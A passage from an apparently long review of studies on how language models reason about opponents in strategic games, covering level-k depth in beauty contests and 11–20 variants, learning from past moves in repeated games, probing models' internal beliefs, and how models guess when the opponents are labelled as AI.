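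High estimates can also be misleading, because they sometimes measure consistency more than depth. Five models had the same estimate, 4.225, in both coordination games with an uncertain opponent, probably because each made the same choice every time.

Jia and colleagues also found that asking models to reason step by step had no reliable effect. It raised Claude 3 Opus's score from 1.13 to 4.26 in the basic competitive game but lowered it from 3.39 to 0.27 in the basic cooperation game. In the one game with human data, 17 combinations of model and prompt scored higher than people.

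### Games with a different choice at every depth

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, set out to avoid both problems. They write a^(k) for the choice of a level-k player, so that

a^(k) = best response to a^(k−1)

A game is level-K distinguishable if the choices a^(0), a^(1), …, a^(K) are all different. An observer can tell a player's depth from a single choice in such a game, provided that the player reasons in this way and starts from the assumed level 0. If a game has a finite number of options, the choices must eventually repeat, which limits how large K can be.

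The researchers adapted three known games and built a new one, Ring 11–20:

| Game | Rules | Choices from level 0 upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | Ask for 50 to 70 and receive it, plus 24 for asking exactly 2 less than the other player, or 8 for exactly 1 less | 70, 68, 66, 64 … 50 |
| All-pay auction | Bid 0 to 10 and pay the bid, win or lose; the higher bid wins 12, and a tie gives each player 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3 … 10 |
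| Nash demand | Demand 1 to 20 and receive it if the two demands total 20 or less; otherwise the lower demand earns 80% of its value and the higher earns nothing | 20, 19, 18, 17 … 11, 9 |
| Ring 11–20 | Five players in a ring ask for 1 to 20 and receive it, plus 10 for asking exactly 3 less than the left neighbour and 3 for exactly 7 more than the right neighbour | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18 … 13 |

The first three are distinguishable up to level 10 and the Ring game up to level 9.

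In the Ring game, a level-0 player ignores the bonuses and asks for 20. A level-k player assumes that both neighbours are at level k − 1 and compares three possible replies:

| Both neighbours ask for | Ask for 3 less | Ask for 7 more | Ask for 20 | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 + 10 = 27 | not allowed | 20 | 17 |
| 17 | 14 + 10 = 24 | not allowed | 20 | 14 |
| 14 | 11 + 10 = 21 | not allowed | 20 | 11 |
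| 11 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 18 + 3 = 21 | 20 | 18 |
| 18 | 15 + 10 = 25 | not allowed | 20 | 15 |

The sequence continues with 12, 19, 16 and 13 and then returns to 20.

The Ring game is a better test than the other three because the correct choice jumps from 11 at level 3 to 18 at level 4. A model that kept subtracting 3 would wrongly get 8 at level 4. In the modified 11–20 game, the choice falls by 2 at each level, so a model could notice the pattern and calculate the level-8 choice in one step, as 70 − 16.

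### When models know the opponent's depth

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. Each model played every game 20 times against each of ten opponents, from level 0 to level 9, so the correct replies had depths of 1 to 10. In one condition, the prompt described how the opponent reasons. These are the percentages of correct replies, with the percentage within one level of the correct depth in brackets:

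| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 (99) | 54 (100) | 49 (91) | 41 (98) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91 (96) | 93 (100) | 84 (94) | 86 (98) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89 (97) | 88 (96) | 88 (90) | 71 (81) |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 90 (100) | 91 (100) | 87 (89) | 87 (89) |

(The Ring figures leave out depth 10, where the correct reply is the same as the level-0 choice.)

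Three of the models were right most of the time, even in the Ring game. Gemma did worse at depths 9 and 10. Sonnet was right only about half the time, but it was almost never more than one level off.

To find out why, the researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, copy out the chain of choices each model wrote while reasoning. They then checked whether each choice was a best response to the one before. Sonnet's individual steps were mostly correct, but its chains were too short. Its reply also matched the move it said it expected, so it had acted in line with its reasoning.

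For example, when Sonnet makes this error against a level-5 opponent in the modified 11–20 game, it predicts a request of 62 and requests 60. The opponent also requests 60, so Sonnet gets no bonus and earns 60. The correct request, 58, would have earned 82. Even requesting 70, which takes no reasoning about the opponent, would have earned more than 60.

The prompt may have caused this error. For opponents at levels 0 to 3, it described the reasoning in words, such as "a basic strategic thinker". From level 4 up, it gave the opponent's level as a number and explained how the levels work. Sonnet began to fall one level short just where the wording changed, so it may have miscounted the numbered levels. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of greater depth.

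Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, reached a similar result with eight models of an earlier generation, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They told the models the opponent's depth in the beauty contest, the 11–20 game and a new game presented only as a six-by-six table of payoffs. Most models could give the correct reply at fairly high depths, and models trained to reason did clearly better.

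Calculation errors did affect scores in the beauty contest, where each step of reasoning requires multiplying by a fraction. The researchers accepted guesses within 5% of the exact answer, and widening this to 10% often improved the scores noticeably. An agent with a calculator would avoid most of these mistakes.

### When models see only past choices

People rarely announce how many steps they take. In their other condition, Zhang and Sarkar removed the description and let the model look up 30 of the opponent's earlier choices. They generated these choices with a formula like the one Zhu and colleagues used for mistakes, but for any number of options:

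chance of choosing s = e^(λ × v(s)) / (sum of e^(λ × v) over all options)

Here v(s) is the payoff the opponent expects from s, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a higher λ means fewer mistakes. By this formula, a level-3 opponent in the modified 11–20 game asks for 64 about 95% of the time when λ is 10, but only 9% of the time, or in about 3 of the 30 records, when λ is 1.

With λ = 10, the models gave these percentages of correct replies, again with the percentage within one level in brackets:

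| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81 (81) | 14 (86) | 2 (6) | 61 (61) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91 (91) | 10 (80) | 1 (1) | 64 (64) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90 (90) | 14 (78) | 3 (4) | 66 (71) |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81 (91) | 18 (90) | 1 (1) | 55 (56) |

Accuracy stayed high in the modified 11–20 game but fell sharply in the auction and the Nash demand game. With λ at 1 or 3, it was far lower still, averaging about 5% over the four games based on the published totals.

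Zhang and Sarkar conclude that models are much worse at inferring an opponent's depth from its play than at reasoning from a description. But part of this gap comes from their scoring, which counts a reply as correct only if it is the best response to the opponent's most common choice. When the opponent sometimes chooses something else, another reply can earn more on average.

The table below gives one example from each game. The earnings are a new calculation from the formula, with λ = 10:

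| Game and opponent | Reply scored as correct | Average earnings | A better reply | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20, level 9 | 50 | 68.3 | 70 | 70.0 |
| All-pay auction, level 4 | 5 | 4.0 | 6 | 4.9 |
| Nash demand, level 3 | 16 | 5.7 | 13 | 9.4 |
| Ring 11–20, level 2 | 11 | 17.7 | 20 | 20.0 |

In the auction, the level-4 opponent usually bids 4 but bids 5 or more over a third of the time, so 6 is a better bid than 5. A model that bid 6 would be one level away from the scored answer, and between 78% and 90% of the models' bids were within one level of that answer. In the Nash demand game, a demand just below the opponent's usual one earns nothing whenever the opponent demands a little less than usual. The better reply is three levels away from the scored answer, which could explain why so few of the models' demands were even within one level of it.

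In the modified 11–20 game, models facing a level-9 opponent asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials. This was the more profitable choice, but the researchers treat it as falling back to level 0.

A similar problem affects the level-0 opponents, whose past choices were completely random in this condition. Against random bids in the auction, a bid of 10 earns 1.5 on average and a bid of 1 earns 0.6, but only the bid of 1 counts as correct. Zhang and Sarkar report that the models went several steps too far against these opponents, which is what they would do if they were trying to earn as much as possible.

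The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the models misread their opponents. The high scores in the modified 11–20 game also do not necessarily show that the models worked out how deeply their opponents reasoned. If an opponent has asked for 64 in 28 of 30 games, a model can reply with 62 without counting the steps the opponent took. Sonnet was more accurate in this game when given past choices (81%) than when given a description (49%), which also suggests that it had trouble counting levels rather than finding the reply.

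The researchers also looked for statements in the models' reasoning that the opponent was thinking about the model's own choice. All four models were more accurate in trials with such statements. For DeepSeek, accuracy was 21% with them and 10% without, averaged over all games and noise levels. This does not show that the statements helped, because a model may be more likely to make them when the opponent's choices form a clear pattern. Sonnet made them in only 6% of trials, yet it had the highest overall accuracy of the four in this condition, about 21%.

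### Making models simulate their opponents

If a model can reason in steps but often doesn't, a program can make it do so. *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes such a program, built around GPT-4. To choose a move at level k, the program first prompts the model once per opponent to predict that opponent's move at level k − 1. Each prompt includes the opponent's past moves and, if needed, predictions from the level below. The program then gives the model these predictions and prompts it to choose a move. With five players and three levels, this takes 21 prompts per move if the program reuses no predictions: one to choose the move, four to predict the opponents' moves and sixteen to predict what each opponent expects the other players to do.

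(The researchers call a player who does not anticipate anyone level 1, so their numbers run one higher than the ones here.)

One test was a beauty contest with p = 0.8, in which one player faced four opponents for ten rounds. All five used GPT-4, but the player's prompting method could differ from the opponents'. With one layer of predictions, the program won 65% of rounds on average, compared with 16% to 41% for the other methods. In an auction where players had to buy water to survive ten days, the program lasted 9.0 days on average, and the best of the other methods lasted 7.7.

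When simply asked to predict its opponents' choices before making its own, the model won only 40% of the rounds in the beauty contest. Putting the predictions into separate prompts therefore seems to have helped beyond the effect of mentioning the opponents.

Comparing the 65% win rate with an equal share of 20% probably overstates the program's advantage. A player whose four opponents all used its own method won between 23% and 54% of rounds, probably because the researchers counted ties as wins for everyone involved. The program also won 85% of rounds against opponents that made simple predictions, but only 46% against opponents that GPT-4 played in the role of a game expert.

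These opponents were unusually easy for GPT-4 to simulate because they were also GPT-4. A person might start from a different level 0 or make different mistakes, which would make the simulation less accurate no matter how many layers it had.

Zhang and colleagues compared the program's guesses with people's. With a second layer of predictions, the program's estimated depth of reasoning was 1.89, up from 0.25 for plain GPT-4 and close to their estimate of 1.91 for readers of financial newspapers. This shows that the program can imitate those readers' average depth, but not that it can predict what they will choose.

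Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) built agents on a similar idea in *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*. In a hypergame, each player has their own understanding of the game, including how they think the other player sees it. Each agent predicts the opponent's number and explains why, then uses the prediction to choose its own.

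The researchers tested the agents in the two-player beauty contest. GPT-4o's average guess was 11.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 22.9 and Claude 3.5 Haiku's was 29.7, all below the average of Grosskopf and Nagel's students. But none of the agents chose 0, the choice that cannot lose. The agents' design may have contributed to this, because it makes the model respond to a prediction, which the game does not require.

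GPT-4o's average guess corresponded to a depth of 3.7 steps, but its written explanations contained only 2.3 levels of belief on average.

### Choosing how many steps to take

Extra steps only help if the opponent takes them as well. Suppose the opponent in the modified 11–20 game is at level 2 and asks for 66. A player who never makes a calculation error would earn the following, depending on the level they assume:

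| Assumed level of the opponent | Expected request | Reply | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | – | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 68 | 66 | 66 |
| 2 | 66 | 64 | 88 |
| 3 | 64 | 62 | 62 |
| 5 | 60 | 58 | 58 |
| 9 | 52 | 50 | 50 |

Only the correct assumption beats making no prediction at all, and the further the player overestimates the opponent, the less they earn.

The same error lowers a player's payoff less in other games. In the all-pay auction, a level-2 opponent bids 2, and the best reply is to bid 3 and earn 9. A player who assumes level 5 bids 6 and still earns 6, but one who assumes level 0 bids 1, loses the auction and gets −1. Overestimating an opponent is the safer mistake in the auction, but in the modified 11–20 game it lowers the payoff more than underestimating by the same number of levels.

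Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli also let their eight models choose how deeply to reason in the beauty contest. Most stopped at three or four steps, although many had shown they could go further. In 37% of its runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking continued to reason after first reaching its final answer. The researchers often saw models reason more deeply, then return to a shallower answer after considering who the opponent was.

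The depth of the models' reasoning depended strongly on how the prompt described the opponent. When the prompt said the opponent was human, each model's most common depth was between two and four steps. Against an expert, six of the eight models usually reasoned all the way to the equilibrium, and against a copy of themselves, all eight did.

Two steps of reasoning would have come close to the target among Nagel's students, but four would have been too many. Even a correctly calculated equilibrium guess can be wrong when the other players are experts. Among Grosskopf and Nagel's game theorists, a guess of 0 would have missed the target by 12 points.

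## Learning about an opponent from its past moves

In a repeated game, a player can learn about its opponent from the opponent's past moves. Zhang and Sarkar gave their models 30 of an opponent's earlier choices, but each model then replied only once. In a longer game, the player sees the opponent's moves one at a time, and the player's own moves influence what the opponent does next.

To use this evidence, a player has to take in the moves so far, form a belief about the opponent, predict its next moves from that belief and choose the best response. Any of these steps can fail while the others work.

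### One game and four mistakes

Take a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. After each round there is a 70% chance of another. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, which means that it cooperates in the first round and then copies the player's previous move. Here are the first four rounds, with C for cooperate and D for defect:

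| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | C | D | C | C |
| Opponent | C | C | D | C |

From round 5 the game lasts another 1/(1 − 0.7) = 3.33 rounds on average. A player who always cooperates from here earns 3 a round, or 10 points in total. A player who always defects earns 5 once and then 1 a round, which comes to 5 + 0.7 × 3.33 = 7.3. The player should therefore cooperate, but a mistake at any step can lead to defection:

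| Step | Done correctly | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Notice that the opponent defected just after the player did | Forget the player's own defection in round 2 |
| Belief | Conclude that the opponent plays tit-for-tat | Remember both defections but put the opponent's down to chance |
| Prediction | Expect cooperation in round 5, and retaliation in round 6 after a defection | Expect cooperation in round 5 but overlook the retaliation |
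| Action | Cooperate | Defect anyway, for instance from a habit of picking a certain option |

If a player makes either of the first two mistakes, the opponent's moves seem to it unrelated to its own. Defecting then looks better in every round, because it earns 5 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. All four mistakes produce the same move, so researchers have to measure beliefs and predictions separately to find out which step failed.

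### Correct predictions that did not change play

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) found that a language model can predict an opponent's moves and still fail to act on those predictions. They had language models from 2023 play 100 rounds of rock–paper–scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. When asked to predict the opponent's next move, Llama 2 70B was right 97% of the time. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, acting on those predictions would have earned about 0.95 points a round. Llama earned about 0.03, close to what random choice earns.

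The models mostly picked the three moves about equally often, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. No opponent can exploit a player who does this, but the player also gains nothing from an opponent who is predictable. Comparing the models only with the equilibrium would therefore have made them look like excellent players.

The base versions of Llama 2 predicted slightly better than the aligned versions at all three sizes, much as Shapira and colleagues found after the first round of their games. The aligned versions earned slightly more, though the difference could be due to chance.

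Akata and colleagues found the same gap in GPT-4, a model from 2023. In their battle of the sexes game, two players earn points only if they choose the same option. The player who prefers that option gets 10 points and the other gets 7. GPT-4's partner alternated between the options, as people often do. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so it matched its partner in half the rounds and averaged 5 points per round. It would have averaged 8.5 by matching its partner's alternation.

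GPT-4 could see the pattern in its partner's moves. It correctly predicted the next move from round 5 onwards when the researchers asked it to, and from round 3 when it only watched the game. When they had GPT-4 make this prediction before each of its own choices, it coordinated better, including with human partners, who also more often believed they were playing with a person.

Another of Akata and colleagues' results is harder to interpret. In a prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 met an opponent that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one, and GPT-4 never cooperated again. It may have kept expecting the opponent to defect, or it may have correctly predicted cooperation and defected to score more. Against an opponent that cooperates whatever happens, defecting earned 10 points a round and cooperating only 8. GPT-4 also defected throughout when the researchers told it the opponent's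 plan in advance.

### Reading beliefs from a model's internal states

A model's answers about its opponent may not reflect the information it uses to choose a move. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) therefore examined the internal states of three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

Each layer of a language model turns the prompt into long lists of numbers. The researchers recorded one such list, h, just before the model chose its move. They then trained a probe, which is a simple formula for estimating something the prompt does not reveal, such as how often the opponent plays each option:

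estimate = W × h + b

The researchers picked the numbers in W and b that best fitted the truth in a set of training games, then tested the formula on other games. They call the formula's estimate the model's internal belief. For comparison, they asked the model the same question in words.

The models played three kinds of game. The first was a repeated game with two options and random payoffs, in which the opponent chose each option with a fixed probability. The second was a three-player poker game with 20 cards. The third was The Chameleon, a party game in which one player has to hide that they don't know a secret word.

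The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements in four of five tasks. The exception was guessing the secret word, for which the researchers used a cruder method without a trained probe. The comparison somewhat favours the probes because, in the repeated games, they were trained on about 2,600 games with known answers, while the models answered without examples.

A probe might also compute the answer itself from past moves stored in the model's internal state. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of formula directly on the payoffs and past moves. The formula did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or telling two types of opponent apart, so Llama, the model used in this check, must have done some of that computation. But the formula estimated the opponent's mix of moves nearly as well as the probe did. This mix is little more than a count of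 past moves, so reading it from the internal state is weak evidence that the model had formed a belief about it.

Accuracy fell when forming a belief about the opponent took more steps. In the easiest version, the prompt gave the mix of moves for each of two possible types of opponent, and probes on the larger models identified the right type more than 75% of the time. When each type had one mix for blue rounds and another for red rounds, accuracy dropped below 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

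### How often actions followed from beliefs

In about 95% of the repeated games, a best response to the probe's estimate would have had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play. That figure includes tiny improvements, because a model that picks the better option 90% of the time still does slightly worse than one that always picks it.

Llama's play closed only 34% of the gap between random choice and the best possible play. Going by the published figures, acting on the probe's estimate would have closed more than 97%. The models also did not fully use the beliefs they stated in words, so the result does not depend on whether the probes measure beliefs properly.

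Part of the loss came from Llama's preference for the letter A. Llama often gave the better option a probability above 90% when it was called A, but the probability was much lower when it was called B. Swapping the order of the options did not remove this preference, so the order did not cause it.

Sobotka and colleagues also pushed the models' internal states in the direction that the probe associates with a different opponent. In the repeated games, this moved the models' choices towards what they would have played against such an opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The probe's direction therefore has some influence on the move, but the models may rely more on information stored elsewhere.

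Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the models' choices more but did not reliably raise their payoffs. Akata and colleagues' remedy, putting the prediction into words, may therefore not work in every game.

A good move also doesn't always require a correct belief about the opponent's type. In the hardest version, the two types differed only in their payoffs, and the probes were least accurate at distinguishing them. Yet Llama chose the best response to the actual opponent 94% of the time. The researchers suggest that it may have reacted directly to the opponent's past moves without first working out the type.

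These three models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out their reasoning. The newer GPT-5.4 mini did much better under the same restriction. Acting on its own stated beliefs would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of two-option games, but in 28.1% of three-option games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering, showed little preference for particular letters.

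### How beliefs change during reasoning

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, tracked beliefs in the written reasoning behind each move. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, with the same payoffs and 70% chance of continuing as in the example above. The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five opponents and saw at most the ten most recent rounds. One opponent, called grim, cooperates until the player defects once, then defects for the rest of the game.

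After each sentence of reasoning, the researchers cut the text off and asked two multiple-choice questions: which of the five types the opponent was, and whether to cooperate or defect. They took the answers from the probabilities the model gave to each option. These are the results before the first sentence and after the last:

| Opponent | Best play | Opponent identified, before → after | Probability of the best move, before → after |
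|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defects | Defect | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Random | Defect | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Grim | Cooperate, but defect once it has started defecting | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

Reasoning seems to have helped against every opponent except tit-for-tat, but much of the improvement came from the model defecting more often overall. Excluding grim, where the best move changes during the game, the average probability of defecting rose from 27–34% before reasoning to 65–94% afterwards. A player who always defected would have scored 100% against three of the five opponents without recognising any of them. The model's good results against the random opponent, which it rarely identified, are therefore not evidence of learning.

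Tit-for-tat is the more revealing opponent because constant defection does badly against it. The model's belief about this opponent affected its moves. It tended to cooperate in rounds where it recognised tit-for-tat and to defect in rounds where it mistook the opponent for one that always defects.

The low score for identifying grim is partly unavoidable. Until the player defects, grim behaves exactly like an opponent that always cooperates. After grim has defected for ten rounds, its visible history is identical to that of an opponent that always defects. Confusing these two does no harm, because defecting is the best response to both.

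The model's belief about its opponent typically settled 29% of the way through the reasoning if the opponent always defected, but 88% of the way through if the opponent played tit-for-tat. The choice of move settled only near the end, and changes in belief tended to come before changes in the intended move. This fits the idea that beliefs guide actions, although Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not alter a belief to see whether the move would change too.

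The model often identified the opponent's type correctly and then switched to a wrong one. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where it ended on the wrong type, the right type had ranked first at some earlier point. That figure probably overstates how often the model abandoned a correct answer, because the readings fluctuated from sentence to sentence and the right type could briefly rank first by chance. In one example, the model identified the opponent as tit-for-tat with high confidence, then reread one of its own earlier defections and reasoned its way to a wrong answer.

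### People and models over 300 rounds

Neither of these studies included people, but *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four models in rock–paper–scissors: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B. Each full game had 300 rounds against one of 15 programmed opponents.

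Seven of the opponents spent 90% of their moves following a fixed rule, such as playing the move that beats their own previous move. The other eight looked for patterns in the player's moves and tried to exploit them. A player could beat any of the 15 by working out its rule.

The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people, but GPT OSS 120B did not, and its win rate against the fixed-rule opponents fell as the game went on. The models and people all did about as badly as random play against the most complex of the fixed rules.

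To explain these differences, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and improves computer programs. Each program received the moves and points of the previous round, updated its memory, and assigned a probability to each of the player's possible next moves. AlphaEvolve favoured programs that were short and predicted the real moves well. For each kind of player, the researchers picked the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

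All of the chosen programs keep a record of the opponent's moves and use it to predict the next one, but the records differ in size:

| Player | What the program counts | Size of the record |
|---|---|---|
| People, GPT OSS 120B | How often the opponent plays each move | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | How often each move follows the opponent's previous move | 3 × 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | How often each move follows the opponent's previous two moves | 3 × 3 × 3 |

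The size of the record matters, for example, when an opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors. The opponent plays each move a third of the time, so the smallest record doesn't help predict its next move. The 3 × 3 record helps because it shows that paper follows rock.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger models win more because they have more complex models of the opponent. But the human program has a second table, with 27 entries, that records how well each of the player's own moves has done after every combination of the previous two moves. With this table, it can learn to beat the cycling opponent without predicting its moves. People may therefore have picked up some of the same patterns in a different way. The program also describes the average of hundreds of people, which could hide individuals who tracked their opponents more closely.

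The models also had the advantage of seeing every earlier round in their prompts, while people saw each result as it happened and had to remember the earlier ones. Part of the gap could therefore come from better records rather than better reasoning about opponents.

"More complex" here means that a model tracks longer patterns, not that it reasons more deeply. All the programs treat the opponent as not trying to predict them, which makes every player level 1. This was a particular weakness against the opponents that adapted. People and GPT OSS 120B lost to the two hardest of these more often than a random player would have, and the stronger models did only slightly better than random.

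Models from a year or so earlier had done less well. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) tested six of them, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek R1, against two opponents that followed simple rules. Against the first, the models finished an average of 4.5 wins ahead, compared with 2.0 for people. Against the second, the models finished 6.4 wins behind, while people finished 6.4 ahead. DeepSeek R1 finished 20 wins behind, even though it was trained to reason.

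Luck may have helped people against the second opponent. After a win it copied the player's last move, and after a loss it repeated its own. The player's best response was to repeat a winning move and, after a loss, switch to the move that beats the one they had just played. Many people tend to repeat after a win and switch after a loss anyway, so they could have done well without working out the rule.

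### What experience corrects

How quickly a player should abandon a wrong belief about an opponent depends on how informative each move is. In one of Sobotka and colleagues' prompts, the first type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and the second type 63%. By Bayes' rule, each A multiplies the odds of the second type by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25, and each B multiplies them by 0.37/0.72 = 0.51. Suppose the opponent is the second type but the player starts 90% sure it is the first. The player will typically need about 8 rounds to reach even odds and 17 to become 90% sure it is the second. A player who reacts half as strongly to each move needs twice as many rounds.

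Llama reacted about as strongly as it should in the first rounds of these games, but too weakly later. By round 10, the correlation between the changes in the three models' internal beliefs and the correct changes had fallen below half of its initial value. The stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also drifted away from Bayes' rule, but more slowly. The opponent in this experiment never changed its strategy, so weak reactions late in the game do little harm if the early moves gave the right impression. They would matter more against an opponent that changed its strategy halfway through.

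In rock–paper–scissors, the stronger models learned faster than people. Against the fixed-rule opponents, Gemini and GPT-5.1 came close to their highest win rates earlier in the game than people did, but people eventually reached a similar level. Both the models and people corrected their initial guesses about the opponent, so the models' lead came mostly from the early rounds.

The results of Tirapongprasert and colleagues show that more experience can also make a belief worse. These are the average probabilities that their model gave to the true type of opponent at the end of its reasoning:

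| Opponent | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 65% | 98% | 100% |
| Random | 8% | 30% | 39% |
| Tit-for-tat | 56% | 48% | 43% |

If a player wrongly expects defection, an opponent that always cooperates keeps providing evidence against that belief, whatever the player does. But if the player defects because of that belief, tit-for-tat defects in return, which seems to confirm it. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the visible history is the same as it would be against an opponent that always defects. The model's average probability of defecting against tit-for-tat rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten.

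To escape, the player has to cooperate once and watch what the opponent does in the next round. With these payoffs, the player loses 1 point by testing an opponent that always defects. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat, the player can return to mutual cooperation and expect to gain about 3.6 points compared with defecting for the rest of the game. The test is worthwhile if the player puts the chance of tit-for-tat above about 22%. The model's estimate of this chance averaged 43% in the last ten rounds, but that average combined games with high estimates and games with very low ones. In the second group, the estimates were too low to justify the test that could have corrected them.

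## Predicting other models, and people who face models

The opponents in most of these experiments were people or simple programs. An AI agent that bids or negotiates may face other AI agents, or people who play differently because they know an AI is playing. In both cases, records of people playing one another are less useful for predicting what opponents will choose.

### Contests between models

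The first beauty contests between models used much weaker models than today's. Lu (2024), in *Strategic Interactions between Large Language Models-based Agents in Beauty Contests*, analysed 150 contests with p = 2/3 between nine early models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM. The highest number allowed varied between contests, so Lu rescaled the guesses to a range of 0 to 100. One model never gave a usable answer. The other eight had average guesses ranging from 38.9 for GPT-3.5 to 59.5 for Llama 2. These averages correspond to a depth of reasoning between 0 and 1.

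The eight averages imply an overall average of 47.7 and a target of 31.8. A player who reasoned one step and guessed 33 would have done well, and GPT-3.5, which usually guessed about 33, earned the most. A player who reasoned all the way to 0 would have been further from the target than any of the eight averages.

Lu also ran 30 sessions of six rounds, in which the models saw the results of up to three earlier rounds. By the last round, the guesses of both GPT models and both Claude models had fallen to about 0. But when Lu used the previous round's average as the starting point for measuring depth of reasoning, the average depth never rose above 1.4. Nagel's students showed a similar pattern.

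In another experiment, Lu mixed GPT-3.5 and PaLM in groups of ten. PaLM players kept guessing about 50 when all ten players were PaLM, but their guesses fell as well when the group included even one GPT-3.5 player.

Lu concludes that a stronger player can speed up everyone's learning, but the other players may simply be copying the winner, as Lu found PaLM sometimes did. If all ten players guess 50, they tie and share the prize, so the results give none of them a reason to change. If one player guesses 33 instead, that player wins alone, and the others have a lower guess to copy.

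The journal version, Lu's *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (July 2025), gives the same estimate of 0 to 1 steps. By October, many newer models were guessing 0 when told that their opponents were AI.

### Labels for the opponents

That result comes from Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*. Kim gave 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the contest with p = 2/3, describing the opponents as humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Each model answered each version 50 times. No opponents actually played, and the prompt did not say how many there were.

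Of the 28 models, 21 guessed clearly lower against AI models than against humans. Kim took each model's median guess, and the median of these across the 21 models was 20 against humans and 0 under both AI labels. Twelve models had a median guess of exactly 0 under both labels.

Kim did not check whether these guesses suited the opponents. The published averages make this possible, because they record what the models themselves guessed against "other AI models":

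| Group of models | Average guess | Target |
|---|---|---|
| All 28 | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| The 12 that usually guessed 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| The other 16 | 13.9 | 9.3 |

(The targets here are two-thirds of the averages.)

The label moved most guesses in the right direction, since models do guess lower than people. But many of the strongest models guessed too low. If all 28 played one another and each made its median guess, the target would be 5.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win with a guess of 5, while the 13 models that guessed 0, including GPT-5 and o3, would lose. They would make the same mistake as the *Spektrum* readers who guessed close to 0.

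Whether 0 is a bad guess depends on which models are playing. It is nearly perfect against the 12 models that usually guessed 0, but GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku alone add 2.9 points to the average of all 28. The label "other AI models" doesn't specify whether such old models are included, so even a player who knew exactly how every model guesses would have had to guess which ones were playing.

Kim also gives the label as "other AI models" in the prompts but as "advanced AI models" in the results. If the models saw the word "advanced", their guesses of 0 were more reasonable.

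A guess of 20 against humans fits an expected average of 30 and lies within the range of targets in the human contests described earlier. By this measure, many of the models predicted people more accurately than they predicted a mixed group of models.

Kim interprets the results as a sign of self-awareness and argues that the models rank themselves above other AIs, and other AIs above humans. The evidence for the first part of this ranking is weaker than for the second, because the 21 models' guesses were on average only about one point lower against "AI models like you" than against "other AI models".

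A model could also guess 0 against its copies just by assuming that they will reason exactly as it does, whether or not it rates itself highly. That assumption was also one possible reading of Alekseenko and colleagues' prompts.

The "like you" label is a rough test of whether a model predicts itself. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 7.7 under this label, so a large group of its copies would produce a target of 5.2. GPT-3.5 averaged 45.4, which would produce a target of 30.3. GPT-5 averaged 0.01 and was almost exactly right about its copies.

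The prompt can matter as much as the model. GPT-4 averaged 41.1 in Lu's contests but 12.9 in Kim's, even against humans. Even a player who knew that its opponent was GPT-4 would have needed to know the prompt to predict the opponent's choice.

### Similar in competition, different in cooperation

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including the beauty contest, auctions, coordination games, the prisoner's dilemma and several public goods games. Most of the games lasted ten rounds.

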